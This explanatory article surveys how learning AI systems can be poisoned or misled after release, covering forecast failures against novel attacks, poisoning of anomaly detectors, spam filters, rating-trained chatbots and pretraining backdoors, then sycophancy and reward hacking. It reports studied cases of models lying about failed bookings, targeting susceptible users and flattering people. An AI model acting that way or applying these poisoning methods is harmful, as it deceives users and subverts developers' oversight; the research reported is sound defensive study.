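A more serious limitation for open environments is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues call their simulated attackers "non-adaptive" because they did not change their queries in response to what the model did, and hope that past usage or a small beta test can supply representative queries. But a forecast based on Microsoft's XiaoIce conversations could have been badly wrong about Tay's first day on Twitter, even if it was accurate about another two years in China.

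### When the test set lacks a kind of attack

Anthropic compares the forecasting method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down. That works unless there is a hot spring at the bottom. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, worked out mathematically what happens when there is one. They split the forecast's error into parts:

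$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual worst score} \approx T + C - G.$$

The rank term, $T$, comes from fitting a line to only a few scores from a random sample. On average, it raises the forecast for nearly any settings a developer would choose, including ten scores and a hundredfold extrapolation. This is consistent with the finding that only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. The curvature term, $C$, appears when the true relationship bends, and can raise or lower the forecast.

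The occupancy term, $G$, pushes the forecast down. It appears when some rare kind of message is much more dangerous than the rest, and the release contains it but the test set does not. If this kind makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all messages, the chance that a test of $m$ messages misses it and a release of $N$ messages includes it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

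Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case. They gave a small language model a secret password, told it not to reveal it, and collected prompts that tried to extract it. Most of the prompts followed standard templates, but a program had optimised 0.32% of them against that model. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the formula gives an 82% chance that the test contains none of the optimised prompts and the deployment contains at least one.

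In a variation, Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family of templates and the deployment prompts from the others. The forecast's typical error grew from a factor of roughly 60 to roughly 5,000. This setup resembles a company testing its system on polite volunteers and then opening it to everyone.

They also tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply began with a word from a list of offensive words. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the real figure was typically between 5 and 246 times higher than forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

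With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, however, the average forecast was too high on four of the five scores examined. Some of those scores, such as the length of a reply, have little to do with harm, so this result doesn't show that a bigger test makes forecasts of abuse safe to rely on. A bigger test does help with rare kinds of message that people already send, because it is more likely to include them.

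It doesn't help with a trick that nobody has invented yet. Schwarzer and Niekum extend their formula to allow the dangerous kind of message to make up different fractions of the test and the release, $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{release}}$:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon_{\text{release}})^N\right].$$

If a group of users invents a trick after the developer has collected the test messages, the first fraction is zero and the first factor is exactly 1, however large $m$ is. If fifty people each send the trick twenty times on a day with a million messages, $\varepsilon_{\text{release}}$ is 0.001 and the second factor is practically 1. The test is therefore certain to miss the trick, which is almost certain to appear after release. As the trick spreads, $\varepsilon_{\text{release}}$ rises, and the developer has more failures to deal with as well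 as a wrong forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the usual overall comparisons between test messages and real traffic can't guarantee that a developer will notice the problem. By two standard measures of the distance between distributions, the test and the release can be arbitrarily similar while the worst message in $N$ is still far more dangerous than a developer would expect from the test. In their proof, only two messages in every $N$ are of the dangerous kind.

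In milder cases, hostile users only do more of what the testers did, and the developer can allow for this in its forecast. If it is confident that high-risk messages will be at most ten times as common in the release as in the test, it can run the forecast for a release ten times as large. This doesn't work for kinds of messages that the test doesn't contain, however large the multiplier.

The developer can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested a version of this on very small language models. Its importance-sampling methods choose inputs that are likely to cause a failure, then reduce the weight of each result to correct for that choice. Using about 65,000 runs of the model, they estimated the chance of events rarer than one in 100,000. The rarest had probabilities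 near one in a billion, and the same number of random runs would almost never have found them.

ARC's methods still need a precise description of what users will type and how often, because the weights are corrected against it. A developer facing an inventive group of users doesn't have that description. The search is useful without the weights, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to happen in practice and may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

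### A test result covers one version

After release, a learning system changes as well as its users. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a test before release measures the state $S_0$. After the first session or the first night's training, the public is using $S_1 = F(S_0, C_0)$, where $C_0$ includes whatever hostile users typed. The developer's test result still holds for $S_0$, which the public no longer uses.

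This also stops evidence from building up. If the bus company's chatbot were frozen, 10,000 clean tests in March and another 10,000 in April would together halve the bound to 1.5 failures in 10,000. If the company retrains it nightly, the March results come from a version that has since been replaced thirty times. They may still be a good guide if the updates were small and the company trusted the data. But the company can no longer apply the rule of three to the combined results, because the rule assumes that every test measured the same failure rate.

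A developer that tests each new version from scratch would need three million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the version fails less than once in a million requests. On Cursor's five-hour schedule, the developer would have to run and judge about 170 tests every second. In practice, a developer will run fewer tests and accept a weaker bound on the failure rate, or update less often.

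Frequent updates also give attackers more chances to get a bad version released. A version that fails at the $3/n$ rate has a 5% chance of passing a test of $n$ messages. If attackers make ten successive candidate versions that bad, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, by the same formula as for repeated attempts.

Retesting with a fixed set of questions about past failures, such as the number 9 prank, will still show whether an update has brought one back. Testing on fresh random messages restores the $3/n$ bound for the new version, at least for ordinary users. Running the same questions on the old and new versions also reveals sudden changes, which are a useful warning even when their cause is unclear.

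A trick that was missing from the original test set will also be missing from the retest, unless someone has since found it and added it. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests that retraining could make this problem worse. An update that uses only ordinary conversations could make the model safer on ordinary messages but no safer on the rare dangerous ones. The test scores would improve, and so would the forecast for the release, but the worst case would stay the same. They derived this from their equations and did not test it experimentally.

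They ran into another problem with fixed checks. To fix bad forecasts, they propose training the model further until its forecasts become accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold. It also seemed to work in their first runs on the WildChat prompts. The forecasts improved in all twelve runs, and the measured risk fell by dozens of orders of magnitude. An automatic check confirmed that the models had stayed close to the originals.

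The check looked only at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each model's output, which in these models starts a hidden passage of reasoning. With the reasoning switched off, every trained model began its reply with asterisks. The researchers examined models of three sizes, and none gave a usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts. The risk of an offensive first word had fallen because the models could no longer hold a conversation. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. In later runs, which changed the models much less, the models still answered normally and the forecasts improved about threefold.

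A learning system can drift in a similar way if its developer retests it with the same checks after every update. Each release decision favours versions that do well on those checks, whether or not they are better at anything else. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend adding measurements that the training never used. In the password game, they generated 8,064 longer replies from a larger model to check whether it leaked the password later in a reply. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them. In 170 of those, the leak came only after the first token, which was the only token the training score measured. After training, it leaked the password in none.

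Retesting is harder still when the system learns through stored memory. Each user's assistant has its own notes, so a million users may have a million different systems. Results from tests with an empty memory apply mainly to new users. The developer can also test with sample memories, but these will contain only the kinds of notes it thought to include.

Attackers who know that a test is coming can also prepare for it. If they have planted a hidden trigger phrase of the kind that NIST describes, only they know what to type. They have then set $\varepsilon_{\text{test}} = 0$ in the formula above, and the developer could retest after every update without finding anything wrong.

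## How can a few users change a model that everyone uses?

A few users can change a shared model by giving it many consistent examples about something that other users rarely mention. Honest input protects some learning systems by diluting hostile input, but only when both concern the same thing. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists dilution among the reasons why developers have seen little risk in learning from user feedback, the common expectation being that honest users will far outnumber hostile ones and drown them out.

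### A detector that learns from what it accepts

The effect is easiest to calculate for an anomaly detector, a program that guards a server by flagging unusual requests. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simple kind. It turns each request into a point in space, for instance by counting the short strings of characters in it, and keeps a running average of these points, called the centre. It accepts any request within a distance $R$ of the centre and then adds it to the average. An attacker who wants a more distant request accepted can't edit the stored data, but can send new requests that drag the centre towards it.

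A hostile request does most when it lies exactly $R$ from the centre, on the line towards the attacker's target, because the detector rejects anything further out. Suppose the detector starts with $n$ honest points and never forgets any. The first hostile point is one of $n+1$, so it moves the centre by $R/(n+1)$. The next moves it by $R/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ hostile points, the centre has moved by

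$$D = R\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \approx R\,\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Solving for $i$ gives the number of hostile points that a shift of $D$ requires:

$$i \approx n\left(e^{D/R}-1\right).$$

The number of points an attacker needs rises exponentially with the distance they want to move the model, because each point counts for less as more points accumulate in memory. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph and prove it again by their own method.

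A detector that never forgets also adapts slowly when normal traffic changes, so many designs keep only a fixed number of points. Suppose each new point replaces an old one chosen at random. The discarded point lies, on average, at the centre, so each hostile point moves the centre by $R/n$ on average, however many came before it. The cost is then

$$i = \frac{nD}{R}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and a target that requires a shift of $5R$, the attacker needs about 147,000 points against the detector that keeps every past point and 5,000 against the one with a fixed memory. Quick adaptation makes poisoning easier because it gives more weight to recent input, which includes the attacker's. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding whichever old point was most similar to the new one, which should preserve some variety in the memory. In their simulations, the number of points the attacker needed still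 grew only in proportion to the distance.

Both formulas assume that every new request is hostile. On a real server, honest requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let $v$ be the hostile share of the traffic, and let the detector have a fixed memory. A hostile request moves the centre forward by $R/n$. An honest one lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by about $D/n$. The centre stops moving when the two effects balance:

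$$vR = (1-v)D, \quad \text{which gives} \quad D = \frac{v}{1-v}\,R.$$

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about $0.053R$ on average, however long the attack lasts. The honest users do dilute the attacker's influence here, and the attacker's share of the traffic sets the limit.

| Shift the attacker wants | Hostile points needed if the detector remembers everything | Hostile points needed with a memory of 1,000 | Share of traffic needed if honest requests keep arriving |
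|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18R$ | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| $1R$ | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| $2R$ | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| $5R$ | about 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

The first row is the most realistic. Kloft and Laskov took web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, and found that a shift of between 0.06 and 0.18 radii would let each attack through. At such short distances, a perfect memory makes the attacker's task almost no harder. The share of traffic that had to be hostile ranged from 5.5% to 15%. For one attack the formula gave 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack failed when 14% of the traffic was hostile and succeeded at 16%.

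The protection lasts only while the detector keeps accepting honest requests. If the centre moves far enough, some honest requests fall outside the limit and the detector stops learning from them, so they no longer pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector stop learning altogether once it rejects too many honest requests.

### One word in a spam filter

Every honest request counteracts the attacker's effect on the detector, because the detector has only one centre. But a spam filter learns about each word separately, so most honest mail doesn't affect what it learns about the word an attacker is targeting.

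A simple filter scores a word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rate in spam}}{\text{rate in spam} + \text{rate in legitimate mail}}.$$

Suppose a company trains its filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "quarterly" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones, so its spam score is 0.09, and the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 100 junk messages that all contain "quarterly" and other ordinary business words. The staff correctly mark them as spam. "Quarterly" now appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.67. If the same happens to enough other words, the company's quarterly report goes to the junk folder, although the attacker sent only 1% of the mail.

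More mail from honest users dilutes the attack only if some of it contains "quarterly". If the company had ten times as much ordinary mail but none of the extra messages contained the word, both rates would fall together and the score would stay at about 0.68. If the extra messages used the word as often as the old ones did, the score would drop to 0.23.

Blaine Nelson and colleagues tried this kind of attack in 2008 on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from its users' mail. They found that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that it was useless. Elie Bursztein, who led research on abuse at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammer groups were trying to get spam past Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of it as "not spam". This tactic, called feedback poisoning, requires only an ordinary account and the click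 of a button.

### Thumbs up for a false answer

A person who rates a chatbot's answers has less control than a spammer, because the chatbot writes the text. Hillel and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested whether that restriction makes ratings safe. Their attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompts and gives thumbs up or thumbs down, but can't edit the answers or change the training data in any other way.

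The attack starts with a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one. The attacker then rewards the false statement whenever it appears and marks down the true one. An even split suits the attacker for a simple reason. If the model never produces the false statement, there is nothing to reward, and if it always does, there is nothing left to teach. In a simplified model with two possible answers, where $q$ is the probability of the false one, rewarding it pushes the model by an amount proportional to

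$$q(1-q),$$

which is largest at $q = 0.5$. The prompts came reasonably close to this. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues then trained on the ratings. They report results for Zephyr and used Qwen as a check. In the standard experiment, the training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were hostile. The other 1,800 came from a public collection and stood in for honest users. The main training method, KTO, learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and does not need a separate reward model.

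One set of false claims was about animals that don't exist. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% when the attacker's prompts had also contained the question the attack was meant to influence. The test questions did not include the attacker's special instructions, so the effect carried over to ordinary use. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

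False financial news spread even more readily. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time without any hostile ratings and about 81% of the time after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues used this case to test whether the number of hostile ratings or their share mattered more. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Changing the number of hostile examples affected the result much more than changing the number of ordinary ones.

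### How far the ratings attack reaches

A multiple-choice question shows the model the false claim, so the model only has to choose it. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about the invented animals and the financial news, the attack had no clear effect with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when up to 40% of the examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Few attackers could supply half of a public chatbot's ratings. The number 9 prank works only if the bus chatbot makes the false claim unprompted, and thumbs-up ratings alone might not make it do that.

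Restricting users to ratings seems to provide much of the model's protection. For comparison, the team gave the attacker direct access to the training data, with the same 200 hostile examples in a set of 2,000. The model then stated the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. Developers give users something closer to that access when they train a chatbot to imitate what people type, as in some of the small-talk systems described earlier.

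Code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues used the usual 200 hostile examples to reward answers that switched off a standard security check on web connections, and the model then did so in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. They suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it accept a new fact in place of what it knows. A model trained on a great deal of public code has seen this shortcut many times, so the ratings only have to make the model use it more often. Coding assistants that learn from their users may therefore be more exposed than the results on invented animals suggest.

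The effect also depended on the training method. Under DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 51% or 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO result comparable to the main one. Their wording leaves open whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but the effect is far smaller either way. The result shows that DPO is not immune, but gives little reason to think that an attack of this size would matter under it.

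The researchers trained on every rating in a simulated log and did not attack a commercial product. A company might filter or limit its ratings before training, and the researchers could not test the effect of that. The study's result on the number of hostile examples is also limited, because the 100 examples made up 1% of the data. Among ten million ratings they would make up 0.001%, far below the range that Hillel and colleagues tested.

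### 250 documents

Much larger experiments on planted documents suggest that shares below 0.001% can still be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who gets documents into a model's pretraining data, the huge body of mostly public text from which it first learns language. This attacker writes every word of the poisoned text, unlike someone who can only rate answers.

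The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, following a well-known rule for using computing power efficiently. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

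The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or one in 29,000 training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and one in 620,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the effect had depended on this share, the largest model should have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

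Two further experiments varied the proportion of poisoned to clean data. In one, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues changed the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The other experiment is closer to a deployed learning system because it took place during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

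Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours and did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. When they continued training the English-to-German model on clean text alone, its backdoor slowly weakened. Their result is therefore strong evidence about how many documents it takes to plant such a behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how much of it would remain in a finished product.

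### What the 2026 studies add

Some of this damage can survive further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, the model was to run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. The team then trained each model on clean data in three stages to make it a command-line agent.

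The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. After all three stages, a trigger that could turn up in ordinary work made the agent run the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of the test prompts at the largest size, 52% at the middle size and 13% at the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate was only 10.5% even at the largest size. The attack would also be less reliable on a single try than these figures suggest. By the repeated-attempts formula from the previous section, a chance of only about 8% per attempt could produce the 93% figure if every prompt were equally vulnerable.

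Without the trigger, the poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005%, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. That rate amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data always rose and fell together. We therefore can't tell from their experiment which one mattered.

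They also found that larger models were easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) similarly reports that an adapter backdoor took hold with fewer poisoned examples in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, although the study had only one to four training runs for each setting of the larger model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how text planted in public discussions can make a model favour one of two named things over the other. Before any poisoning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the promoted one in 55% of tests. This rose to 58%, 65% and 74% when planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training text. After the fine-tuning on instructions that developers usually do, this model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest rate, while models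 with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

These findings are compatible because the attackers had different goals. A preference between two named things can come up in any conversation, so clean fine-tuning has many opportunities to change it. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger phrase, so fine-tuning on it has almost no opportunity to remove the backdoor. That would explain why the preference faded and the backdoor lasted, though no experiment has compared the two in the same models.

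General damage to a model is a different matter again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. They write $\varepsilon$ for the corrupt share and $\Delta$ for the relative increase in perplexity, and find that approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

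The values of $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In theory, $a = 2$ for a learning problem where everything varies smoothly, so halving the corrupt share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and they spend most of their paper trying to explain why. Whatever the exponent, the damage falls as the corrupt share does, so honest data protects a model's overall quality. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned models wrote normally until someone typed the trigger.

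### Which honest users count

Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings gave so little protection in their tests because the hostile examples all push the model in the same direction, while ratings of unrelated answers push it in directions that have nothing to do with the false claim. They did not test this hypothesis separately. It fits the spam filter, where mail that never mentions "quarterly" doesn't change that word's score.

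The ordinary data in their experiment came from a general collection of questions and answers, and presumably contained little about the fake headlines. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the clean text did not contain the trigger. Both teams showed that a large amount of unrelated clean data does not dilute an attack. Neither tested what happens when many honest people rate answers to the same question the attacker is asking, which is what defenders of dilution have in mind.

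The useful figure for the bus company is the hostile share of ratings about the same subject. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 ratings in a day, including four hostile ratings about the number 9 bus from each of 50 pranksters. Those 200 ratings are 0.2% of the total. If only 40 honest passengers rate an answer about the number 9 that day, with one rating each, the pranksters supply 200 of the 240 ratings about that bus, or 83%. In the running-average detector, that share would be enough to move the centre by five radii.

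If the prank were about the central station, there might be 5,000 honest ratings on the subject, and the 200 hostile ones would make up less than 4% of the total. Popular subjects are therefore safer than obscure ones, at least if language models behave somewhat like the detector. A trigger phrase is the extreme case of an obscure subject, because there is no honest data about it.

More users help only if they bring more honest ratings on the same subject. With ten times as many passengers, there would probably be 400 honest ratings about the number 9, and the pranksters' share would fall from 83% to 33%. An invented phrase would still get no honest ratings, and the attacker's 200 entries would be harder to find because the company would have ten times as much data to search.

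Honest passengers may also help over time by giving false answers a thumbs down, since those ratings concern the same subject the pranksters targeted. But they arrive only after the company has released the poisoned version, and they have to outweigh whatever ratings the pranksters add in the meantime. A passenger who believes that the number 9 no longer runs also has no reason to complain about the answer.

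If a company retrains more often, and only on its newest data, each batch contains fewer honest ratings to offset a burst of hostile ones. Suppose 40 honest ratings about the number 9 bus arrive evenly over a day, so that a five-hour batch contains about eight. Pranksters who submit 200 ratings in those five hours would supply 96% of the batch's ratings on that subject. The company could reduce their share by mixing in older data, as the detector with a full memory does, but its chatbot would then learn about real route changes more slowly.

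## Can user approval lead a system astray without an attacker?

A learning system can go wrong even if all its users are honest, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Suppose a passenger asks a bus company's chatbot whether the last number 9 bus will get her to the station in time for her train. She will probably give "yes, easily" a thumbs-up and "probably not" a thumbs-down, before she finds out which is true. If the company trains the chatbot on many ratings like hers, it will become more reassuring whether or not the buses run on time.

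This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The best-known kind is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

### What a thumbs-up measures

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why people reward bad answers without meaning any harm. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its consequences occur, and they can't see everything the system did.

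Ratings also come from a small and unusual sample of conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat on a friendly note. The team trained a model to predict hearts, and it gave low scores to some proper refusals because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

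Even a modest preference for agreeable answers can make a model much more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the model writes 100 possible answers, 30 of which agree with her. If six of the ten answers the reward model scores highest agree, training on those ten pushes the model from 30% agreement towards 60%. This can happen even if agreeing answers score worse on average, because clumsy flattery may lower the average while a few polished examples score highest.

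Researchers disagree about whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that sycophancy arises mostly earlier, in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers that developers choose. It also argues that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers, who benefit when flattery keeps people engaged, to users, who bear most of the risk. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence. One study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but a check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result. An analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

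Both sides could be right if preference training amplifies a tendency the model already has. In the example above, the model must produce some answers that agree with the user before the reward model can give them higher scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail about the training and the decision to release the update.

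OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the ratings signal and kept the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

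Before release, the new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well in both training and the A/B test, whatever else had changed.

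OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model at length said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed this unease against good test results and happy users and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

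The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first change addresses the April mistake most directly, because it would have allowed the testers' doubts to stop the release. OpenAI also plans an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers give feedback before launch. This will help if OpenAI asks volunteers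 what the model got wrong, but if it mainly asks whether they like the model, the feedback could mislead it as the A/B test did.

### Simulated users who could be swayed

The year before, Williams and colleagues had tested what happens when a developer trains repeatedly on flawed approval. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, which Hilel and colleagues also used, and repeated the process with the new version.

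They tried four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as gambling.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, and users could not see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political chats, users' questions revealed their opinions.

Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

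At first, every simulated user rewarded answers like these. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice and only some were open to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating nearly everyone else properly.

The model could single out susceptible users because each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant might keep in memory. The notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues removed these hints in follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original notes,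 perhaps because its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the difference. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Removing sensitive personal details from the notes would not reliably prevent targeting, because the model can learn to use any detail that predicts approval.

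Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. The team then mixed safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little, although the models did better on the public tests.

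Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, however, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of making them, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter caught the lies but often missed this subtler behaviour, so training continued to reward it.

These experiments show what training can do when users reward bad answers, but they can't show how common this is among real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that led simulated users to reward such answers, and they acknowledge some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. They did find similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

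### Approval from real people

Han and colleagues later gathered evidence from real users. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on helpfulness and safety, and for two of them added a reward for answers likely to receive a heart. They then randomly assigned Meta's users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
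|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes were a reward hack. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people liked to end a chat with one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed something unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Yet the number of hearts rose, most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The goodbyes may not have caused the increase, since the replies had also become more cheerful, but a developer who watched only the hearts would not have noticed a problem.

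The cheerful tone may also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that training models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by about 11 points when the user had also stated a belief. These models were trained directly to be warm, not through ratings, so the study shows only that a pleasing tone can lead to more errors.

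Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions to it. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual. This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that some people reward answers that may harm them, though the study mostly measured potential rather than actual harm.

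About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the potential for harm was generally greater in those conversations. This pattern would appear if the system targeted vulnerable users, but also if distressed people asked for more reassurance and direction than others do. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.
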